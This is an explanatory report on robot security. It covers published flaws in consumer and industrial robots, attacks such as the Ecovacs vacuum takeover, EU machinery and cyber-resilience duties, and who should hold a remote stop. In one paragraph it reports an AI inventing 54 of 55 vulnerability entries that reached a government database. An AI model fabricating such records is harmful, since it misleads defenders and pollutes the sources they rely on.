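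Alias Robotics, the company behind most of the study, develops CAI and makes a defensive product called the Robot Immune System. The paper argues that robots now need AI-based defences of that kind. The company's commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication, though the flaws are specific enough for others to check.

Azdoufal's access to DJI's vacuums is perhaps better evidence of how much skill an attack takes, because he found the flaw by accident, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. However, he could already program, and he had no further protection to defeat once he had logged in.

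Finding flaws in harder targets still takes expert work. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* (2026) describes how the security company Forescout used Claude models to search the networking software found in many industrial and medical devices. The researchers first wrote 32 search rules based on years of earlier investigations. The automated analysis then produced 362 findings in 10 hours, and about 80 more hours of checking confirmed 99 of them. The system rediscovered only 33 of 82 known flaws and had more trouble with logic errors than with memory errors.

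An attacker can skip much of that checking because one flaw that works is enough. The models cost Forescout at most about $2,300, less than half the price of a Yarbo mower. AI tools have improved since Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran their March study, so the barrier is probably lower now, though their experiment doesn't measure how low.

### From demonstration to attack

The public evidence about attacks on robots ranges from experiments on a laboratory bench to the harassment of people at home.

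| Evidence | Examples | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | The altered safety program on the MiR100; the G1 Bluetooth attack | The attack works on a robot the researchers control |
| Researcher access to a live fleet | DJI's vacuums, Yarbo's mowers, Hookii's mowers | An outsider could reach customers' robots |
| Malicious use | Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 | Somebody used such access against owners |

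Ransomware for robots, which disables a machine until its owner pays, belongs in the first row. In 2018, IOActive infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with a demonstration version that disrupted their work and blocked a factory reset. In 2020, Mayoral-Vilches and other researchers described Akerbeltz, a similar demonstration for Universal Robots' arms.

Access to a live fleet is more serious, because if a researcher can get in, someone else may have done so already. In the Hookii study, the team found that an outside computer had been connected to the mowers' broker for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 megabytes. The team did not identify the computer, which might have belonged to a contractor, a curious owner or an intruder.

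The clearest malicious case is the 2024 takeover of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities, which the investment firm Activant Capital cites as a warning about robot security. Owners reported hearing racist abuse through the speakers. Ecovacs attributed the intrusions to passwords that owners had also used for other services. If so, the attackers could reach only vacuums whose owners' passwords had leaked, not the whole fleet.

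At DEF CON that August, researchers demonstrated a different way to break in, using Bluetooth to switch on the cameras and microphones of Ecovacs robots. A third weakness became public in January 2025. GCVE (2025) records that plugins in the Ecovacs app did not properly check the server's certificate, so someone intercepting the connection could steal a user's login token. Version 3.0.0 of the app fixed it. The record lists a demonstration of this flaw but no attack. An intruder who logs in with a reused password exploits no software flaw, so the 2024 harassment could easily be missing from every vulnerability database.

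For commercial and industrial robots, the evidence is mostly demonstrations and advisories. In 2026, TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* announced in its headline that malware was targeting industrial robots, but the article describes a software flaw. The flaw, in the PolyScope 5 software of Universal Robots' arms, let an attacker on the same network run commands without a login. It has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and version 5.25.1 fixes it. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw, but it can only count attacks that someone notices and reports.

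Triton and the false stops on Polish railways show that attackers have the skill and motive to target safety equipment outside robotics. They may so far have had easier targets than robots. Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026) summarises 7.4 million malware transactions that the security company Zscaler blocked between September 2025 and August 2026. Routers and cameras received over 93% of the attacks aimed at a specific type of connected device. Most of the malware was Mirai, which uses infected devices to flood websites with traffic. Routers work as well as robots for this purpose and are far more common.

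This protection could disappear quickly. Mirai's operators don't care what a device does, but an extortionist would, because a warehouse that loses money every minute its robots stand still is a better target than a household router.

### What the counts leave out

Researchers mostly test what they can afford. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026), Laflamme says he and a colleague pooled money to buy a Unitree robot and spent seven days working on it in the colleague's home. Few people can buy a production line to test. Even Quarta and colleagues, who had an ABB arm, did not carry out their most destructive attack because the arm was too expensive to break. The long list of flaws in vacuums, mowers and Unitree's robots therefore doesn't prove that industrial robots are safer.

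The number of people doing this work is also small. Makris helped find the tunnel in the Go1, the shared Bluetooth keys in Unitree's later robots and the flaws in Yarbo's mowers. Without his work, both manufacturers might have fewer flaws on record.

Counts also depend on whether anyone formally records the flaws. Alias Robotics issued the CVE numbers for many of the MiR flaws in 2020, but GCVE later showed no new records from the company over 180 days. The company's researchers chose not to request CVE numbers for the 38 flaws in their 2026 study, because they think the system does little to get robots repaired. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* announced an earlier list, which had more than 280 flaws at launch. In a forum thread about that list, the company wrote that many flaws never reached the official lists.

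Other entries describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an AI invented 54 of 55 flaws from a single source, and that they still reached the US government's database. Those entries didn't concern robots, but a robot database that copies official records could pick up similar ones. Genuine discoveries are also rising fast. IPinfo counts more than 17,000 new entries a month in October and November 2026, about four times the 2025 average. A jump in reported robot flaws next year could therefore mean better searching, worse robots or more invented reports.

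Attacks are harder to count than flaws because the victim has to recognise them. A robot that stops for no visible reason looks broken, and Schneider Electric's own engineers mistook the first Triton shutdown for a mechanical failure. A company that discovers an attack may not want to tell its customers. If intruders attack 20 commercial fleets in a year, and operators recognise half of the attacks and disclose one in five of those, the public hears of two. The public would also hear of two if there were only four attacks and operators recognised them all but disclosed half.

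Some attacks on fleets may also be counted in other statistics. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck tracked 694 exploited flaws of all kinds between January and November. Attackers used 127 of them to look for passwords and keys, and such attempts grew from about 1% of recorded exploitation in January to at least a quarter in September and October. An attacker who finds a fleet's cloud key on an ordinary web server can command the robots without exploiting a flaw in any of them, and investigators may record only the web server break-in.

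## What does the law require, and should manufacturers hold a remote stop?

Hypershell told the researchers who tested its exoskeleton that it wasn't pursuing vulnerability reports. Two European Union laws will soon require manufacturers to accept such reports, fix the flaws and protect their machines against tampering. To deliver those fixes, a manufacturer needs a way to change the software on robots it has already sold, and anyone who can change that software can usually stop the robots too.

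### Machines that have to withstand attackers

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Section 1.1.9 of its safety requirements covers "corruption", meaning accidental or deliberate interference with a machine's software, data or connections. Connecting another device to the machine, on site or remotely, must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify and adequately protect the software and data that the machine's safety depends on. The machine must be able to show which safety-relevant software it has installed. It must also collect evidence of any change to its software or settings, authorised or not.

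Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" to cause a hazard, where the risks call for it. They must also keep a record of each version of the safety software for five years after upload.

A safety controller with a default password, like the one on the MiR100, would be hard to justify under these rules, because researchers have publicly shown how to misuse it. But the regulation doesn't define "adequately". Neither section requires signed software or attestation, so a manufacturer might meet the software identification rule by using a version number that a compromised robot could fake.

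The regulation also requires several familiar stop designs. Emergency stops must latch, and remote-controlled machines must have a deadman stop and respond only to their intended control units. Crane receivers that obey recorded commands, like those Andersson and colleagues tested, probably wouldn't comply.

The law requires a remote stop "where relevant" for autonomous mobile machines such as the forty warehouse robots. A supervisor must be able to remotely stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and must not be able to do anything else through this function. The robot's own safety functions must keep working whatever the supervisor orders. These limits would thwart an intruder who tried to switch off a scanner from the console.

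Two other conditions could help an attacker. The machine must not run while the supervisory function is inactive, so anyone who can disable that function can halt the fleet. The supervisor may use the function only when they can see the machine's working area, directly or through cameras. Read literally, this condition applies to stopping as well as starting, so an attacker who blocked the cameras' view could prevent a remote stop.

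The regulation excludes road vehicles and farm tractors that have their own EU approval rules, machines designed specially for the military or police, and most household appliances, probably including robot vacuums.

In a joint position published by CEMA (2026), which represents European farm machinery makers, industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to December 2027, to match the second EU law. A Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms that the start date remained the same after an amendment in July 2026.

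According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), that amendment means machines no longer have to meet the EU AI Act's technical rules for high-risk systems directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding rules into machinery law by 2 August 2028. Those rules may include another stop function, because the AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

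Manufacturers will have little time to learn what adequate protection means. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that EN 50742, the standard meant to explain this, was still in its final vote in early October 2026. The standard sets the level of protection each safety function needs, from level 0 for machines on completely isolated networks to level 3 for machines very likely to be attacked. Following it is voluntary, but once the EU lists it in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Until then, each manufacturer has to show without that presumption that its machines comply.

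### Updates and the 24-hour report

The second law, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, covers most products that contain software and connect to another device or a network, so it also applies to robot vacuums. A warehouse robot generally has to meet both laws.

Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers may not bring products with known exploitable vulnerabilities to market. They must provide a contact for reporting flaws, fix flaws without delay and distribute the fixes securely, normally free of charge. This support must reflect how long people are expected to use the product, and must last at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. A factory robot built to run for 15 years may therefore need support for much longer than five years.

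Consumer products should install security updates automatically unless the owner opts out. The act's preamble exempts industrial settings where an automatic update could interrupt work, so a warehouse can choose when its robots restart.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duty started earlier, on 11 September 2026. The duty covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to warn a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also inform affected users. Severe incidents, such as a break-in that lets someone plant malicious code in an update, have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines.

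The flaws in Yarbo's mowers and Unitree's G1 would probably not have triggered the 24-hour deadline, because researchers found them and there was no public evidence of malicious use. Manufacturers may report such flaws voluntarily.

All reports go through one platform, which will hold details of flaws that attackers are using and nobody has fixed. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls this collection an extraordinary target. National teams can delay forwarding a report when sharing it would be too risky. A delay leaves fewer copies to steal, but it also means fewer defenders know about the flaw.

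### Standards, vehicles and other countries

Beyond these two laws, most of the relevant rules are voluntary or apply only to vehicles.

| Rule | What it adds | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Assessment of cyber threats that could make an industrial robot unsafe | Nobody by itself; customers can require it in contracts |
| IEC 62443 | Secure development, and security requirements for industrial control systems and their components | Nobody by itself; EN 50742 accepts it as an alternative method |
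| UN Regulation 155 | A system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life | Vehicle manufacturers seeking approval where the rule applies, including the EU and Japan |
| UN Regulation 156 | Controlled, traceable updates; a failed update must leave the vehicle on its previous version or in a safe state | The same manufacturers |

The United States and China have also concentrated on vehicles. A US Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bans passenger cars that contain certain connectivity or self-driving software from companies tied to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. One of its aims is to prevent remote access to cars on American roads. Since July 2026, a California law known as AB 1777 has allowed emergency officials to tell a robotaxi company to keep its cars out of an area. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet.

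China's mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, GB 44495 and GB 44496, took effect for new models in January 2026. A broader Chinese rule from 2021 gives makers of network products two days to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry, even if nobody has exploited it. A company that sells robots in both China and the EU may therefore have to describe an unrepaired flaw to the Chinese government before the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires it to report anything.

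### A flaw in a safety controller

Suppose in March 2029 the manufacturer of the warehouse robots learns that someone has loaded an altered safety program onto a customer's robot. The manufacturer has sold 1,000 robots of this model in the EU since both laws took full effect. On day 2 it finds a workaround, which is to disconnect the port that engineers use to load safety programs. A tested repair is ready on day 20.

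| When | What the manufacturer has to do | Law |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Start corrective action and tell the authorities in each country where it sold the robots that they present a risk | Machinery Regulation |
| Within 24 hours | Send an early warning to the cybersecurity authorities | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Within 72 hours | Describe the flaw in general terms and the measures customers can take | Cyber Resilience Act |
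| After learning of the attack | Inform affected customers | Cyber Resilience Act |
| By day 16 | Send the final report, 14 days after the workaround became available | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Day 20 | Release the repair | Both |

Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must inform the authorities if a flaw means that its robot breaks the safety rules and puts people at risk. This duty applies even if only a researcher has found the flaw and no one has used it in an attack.

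The repair might have been ready on day 3 without the safety tests. Suppose the repair makes the safety controller check its program continuously, which delays its reaction to a person by 0.04 seconds. At 2 metres per second, the robot then travels another 8 centimetres before it brakes. If the protective field had only 5 centimetres to spare, the repaired robot could hit someone when the old version would have stopped in time, and the update would put this fault in all 1,000 robots.

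Neither law sets a number of days for the repair. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to take corrective action "immediately", and the Cyber Resilience Act requires them to fix flaws "without delay" in relation to the risk. A manufacturer can probably justify 17 days of testing if the workaround protects the robots in the meantime. Disconnecting the port doesn't help a robot that already has an altered program, so customers also need to check that each robot still stops when someone blocks its protective field.

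Customers won't know to disconnect the port without an early warning, but a warning sent to hundreds of warehouses will probably reach attackers too. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by explaining the workaround without describing how the attack works. In justified cases, the Cyber Resilience Act also lets manufacturers delay publishing details of a repaired flaw until users have had a chance to install the repair.

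A manufacturer that tests an update doesn't always have to certify the robot again. The Machinery Regulation requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change the manufacturer had not planned that creates or increases a danger and makes certain extra protective measures necessary. The Cyber Resilience Act has its own criteria for substantial modifications, and according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, security updates usually don't meet them under the Commission's guidance, but one may if it introduces cybersecurity risks the original assessment did not foresee. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that this guidance, published on 27 July 2026, isn't binding.

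A warehouse operator could write its own fix instead of waiting for the manufacturer's. There is a good legal reason to wait, because if the operator's fix amounts to a substantial modification, the operator takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the machines it changed.

The Cyber Resilience Act gives owners of older robots less protection. For products sold before 11 December 2027, it requires only the reports, unless someone substantially modifies the product later. A manufacturer could report an attack on such a robot within 24 hours, never repair the flaw, and still comply with the Act, although machinery law might require it to act.

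### The case for a stop in the manufacturer's hands

The Machinery Regulation gives a remote stop to the person supervising the robots. It doesn't say whether the manufacturer should have one as well.

Recalls are probably the best reason to give manufacturers a remote stop. If a fault keeps a mower's blades turning after someone lifts it, the manufacturer could stop every connected mower within minutes. A recall letter would miss owners who have moved, and others would ignore it. A manufacturer with staff on duty overnight could also halt a runaway robot while its owner is asleep.

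A remote stop can also make stolen machines less useful. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some were taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the machines had been locked remotely and they could not use them. CNN relied on an unnamed source, who said the thieves were looking for a way around the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

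The writer Cory Doctorow drew a different lesson from the case that month. He argued that if the company can lock a tractor in Chechnya, then someone who breaks into its systems, or a government that pressures it, can lock tractors elsewhere. During harvest week, that could stop work across a whole region.

### What Ruter found in its buses

Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, tested its own vehicles for this kind of access. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) describes the tests, which covered a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. They took place inside a mountain, which shut out external signals.

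The Yutong bus could receive software updates and diagnostic commands over a mobile connection. This connection gave Yutong access to the battery and power management systems, and according to ScandAsia, the company could in theory use that access to stop the bus. The VDL bus had no remote updates. The cameras on both buses had no internet connection, so spies could not get in through them.

Some press reports made stronger claims than Ruter did. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by Newsday, that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". Ruter said the access could "in theory" be exploited to affect the bus, as quoted by Fortune (2025), and did not accuse Yutong of using it.

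Yutong denied that anyone could manipulate the steering, brakes or acceleration through its software, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). This doesn't fully address Ruter's concern, because a bus that loses power will stop even if nobody touches those systems. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports that Yutong also said its remote updates need the operator's approval and cover only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Those limits would address much of the concern only if the bus itself, rather than Yutong's server, enforces them.

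The VDL bus avoids the problem, but a technician has to connect a cable to update it. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) reports that Norway has 850 Yutong buses. If each update took half an hour, updating that many by cable would take technicians 425 hours, and any security flaw would remain in the last buses until they were updated. Ruter stayed with connected buses, but it announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and began working with the authorities on national rules.

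UN Regulation 155 mainly makes the manufacturer responsible for keeping intruders out, so it doesn't settle this dispute. Ruter also has to consider what happens if the intruder is the manufacturer or a government with power over it.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, whose chips run AI data centres and many robots, made the general case against such controls in August 2025. Some US politicians wanted AI chips to include ways to track or disable them, and Chinese officials had just questioned the company about possible backdoors. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a permanent control built into a chip is a single point of failure that attackers would eventually find. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

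Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest, since foreign customers might avoid chips that the US government could switch off. Its technical point still fits Yarbo and Unitree, whose remote access outsiders could also use. But Reber accepted functions such as finding or wiping a lost phone, because the user knows about them and controls them. His objection therefore applies much more to a hidden or compulsory stop than to a theft lock that a farmer chooses to switch on.

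Even a manufacturer that promises its robots have no kill switch can stop them all if they install whatever it signs, because it can send an update that makes them stand still. The Cyber Resilience Act's default of automatic updates will give many makers of consumer robots this ability. A government that wanted to use it could order the company to write a stop function, even if none existed beforehand.

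### Comparing who holds the control

| Who can stop the robots | What this protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Faults shared by many customers' robots; theft, while the robot is online; owners who ignore a recall | A stolen credential or a government order can stop every customer's robots |
| Owner | Danger on the owner's site; pressure on the manufacturer | The owner may be asleep, out of reach or unwilling to stop a faulty robot |
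| Public authority | Companies and owners who refuse to stop dangerous robots | The authority may abuse the control, and an intruder there could reach several manufacturers' fleets |
| Several parties jointly | Theft from, or coercion of, any one party | A needed stop may come late, or not at all if one party doesn't answer |

Joint control can use the same threshold approval as signing keys, for example by requiring any two of the manufacturer, the owner and a public authority to agree. This works for a recall, which can usually wait an hour, but it is too slow when a robot is pushing someone against a wall. The stop button on the robot and the owner's remote stop should therefore work without anyone else's approval.

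In California, officials decide which area robotaxis must leave, and the company sends the command, so the police don't need credentials for the cars. The company still has to check that the message came from an official, or an impostor could clear an area of robotaxis.

The manufacturer may also go out of business. When Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing, it warned families that the robot would stop working without its cloud service. If a warehouse's robots were designed to stop whenever they lost contact with the manufacturer's server, they would stop too when that server shut down. The Cyber Resilience Act will require a company to warn its users before it closes, but not to keep its servers running. The heartbeat that keeps the robots running should therefore come from the owner's system.

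For most commercial fleets, the best starting point is for the owner to hold the remote stop, with exceptions agreed in advance. The owner could let the manufacturer lock a robot that the owner has reported stolen, and could let the manufacturer and a safety authority jointly halt a dangerous model if the owner doesn't respond within a day. Households need a shorter deadline because few people watch for messages from their mower's manufacturer. The robot has to check these approvals itself. It also has to require the owner's consent for updates, or the manufacturer could use an update to remove the check. Requiring consent would sometimes delay an urgent security fix.
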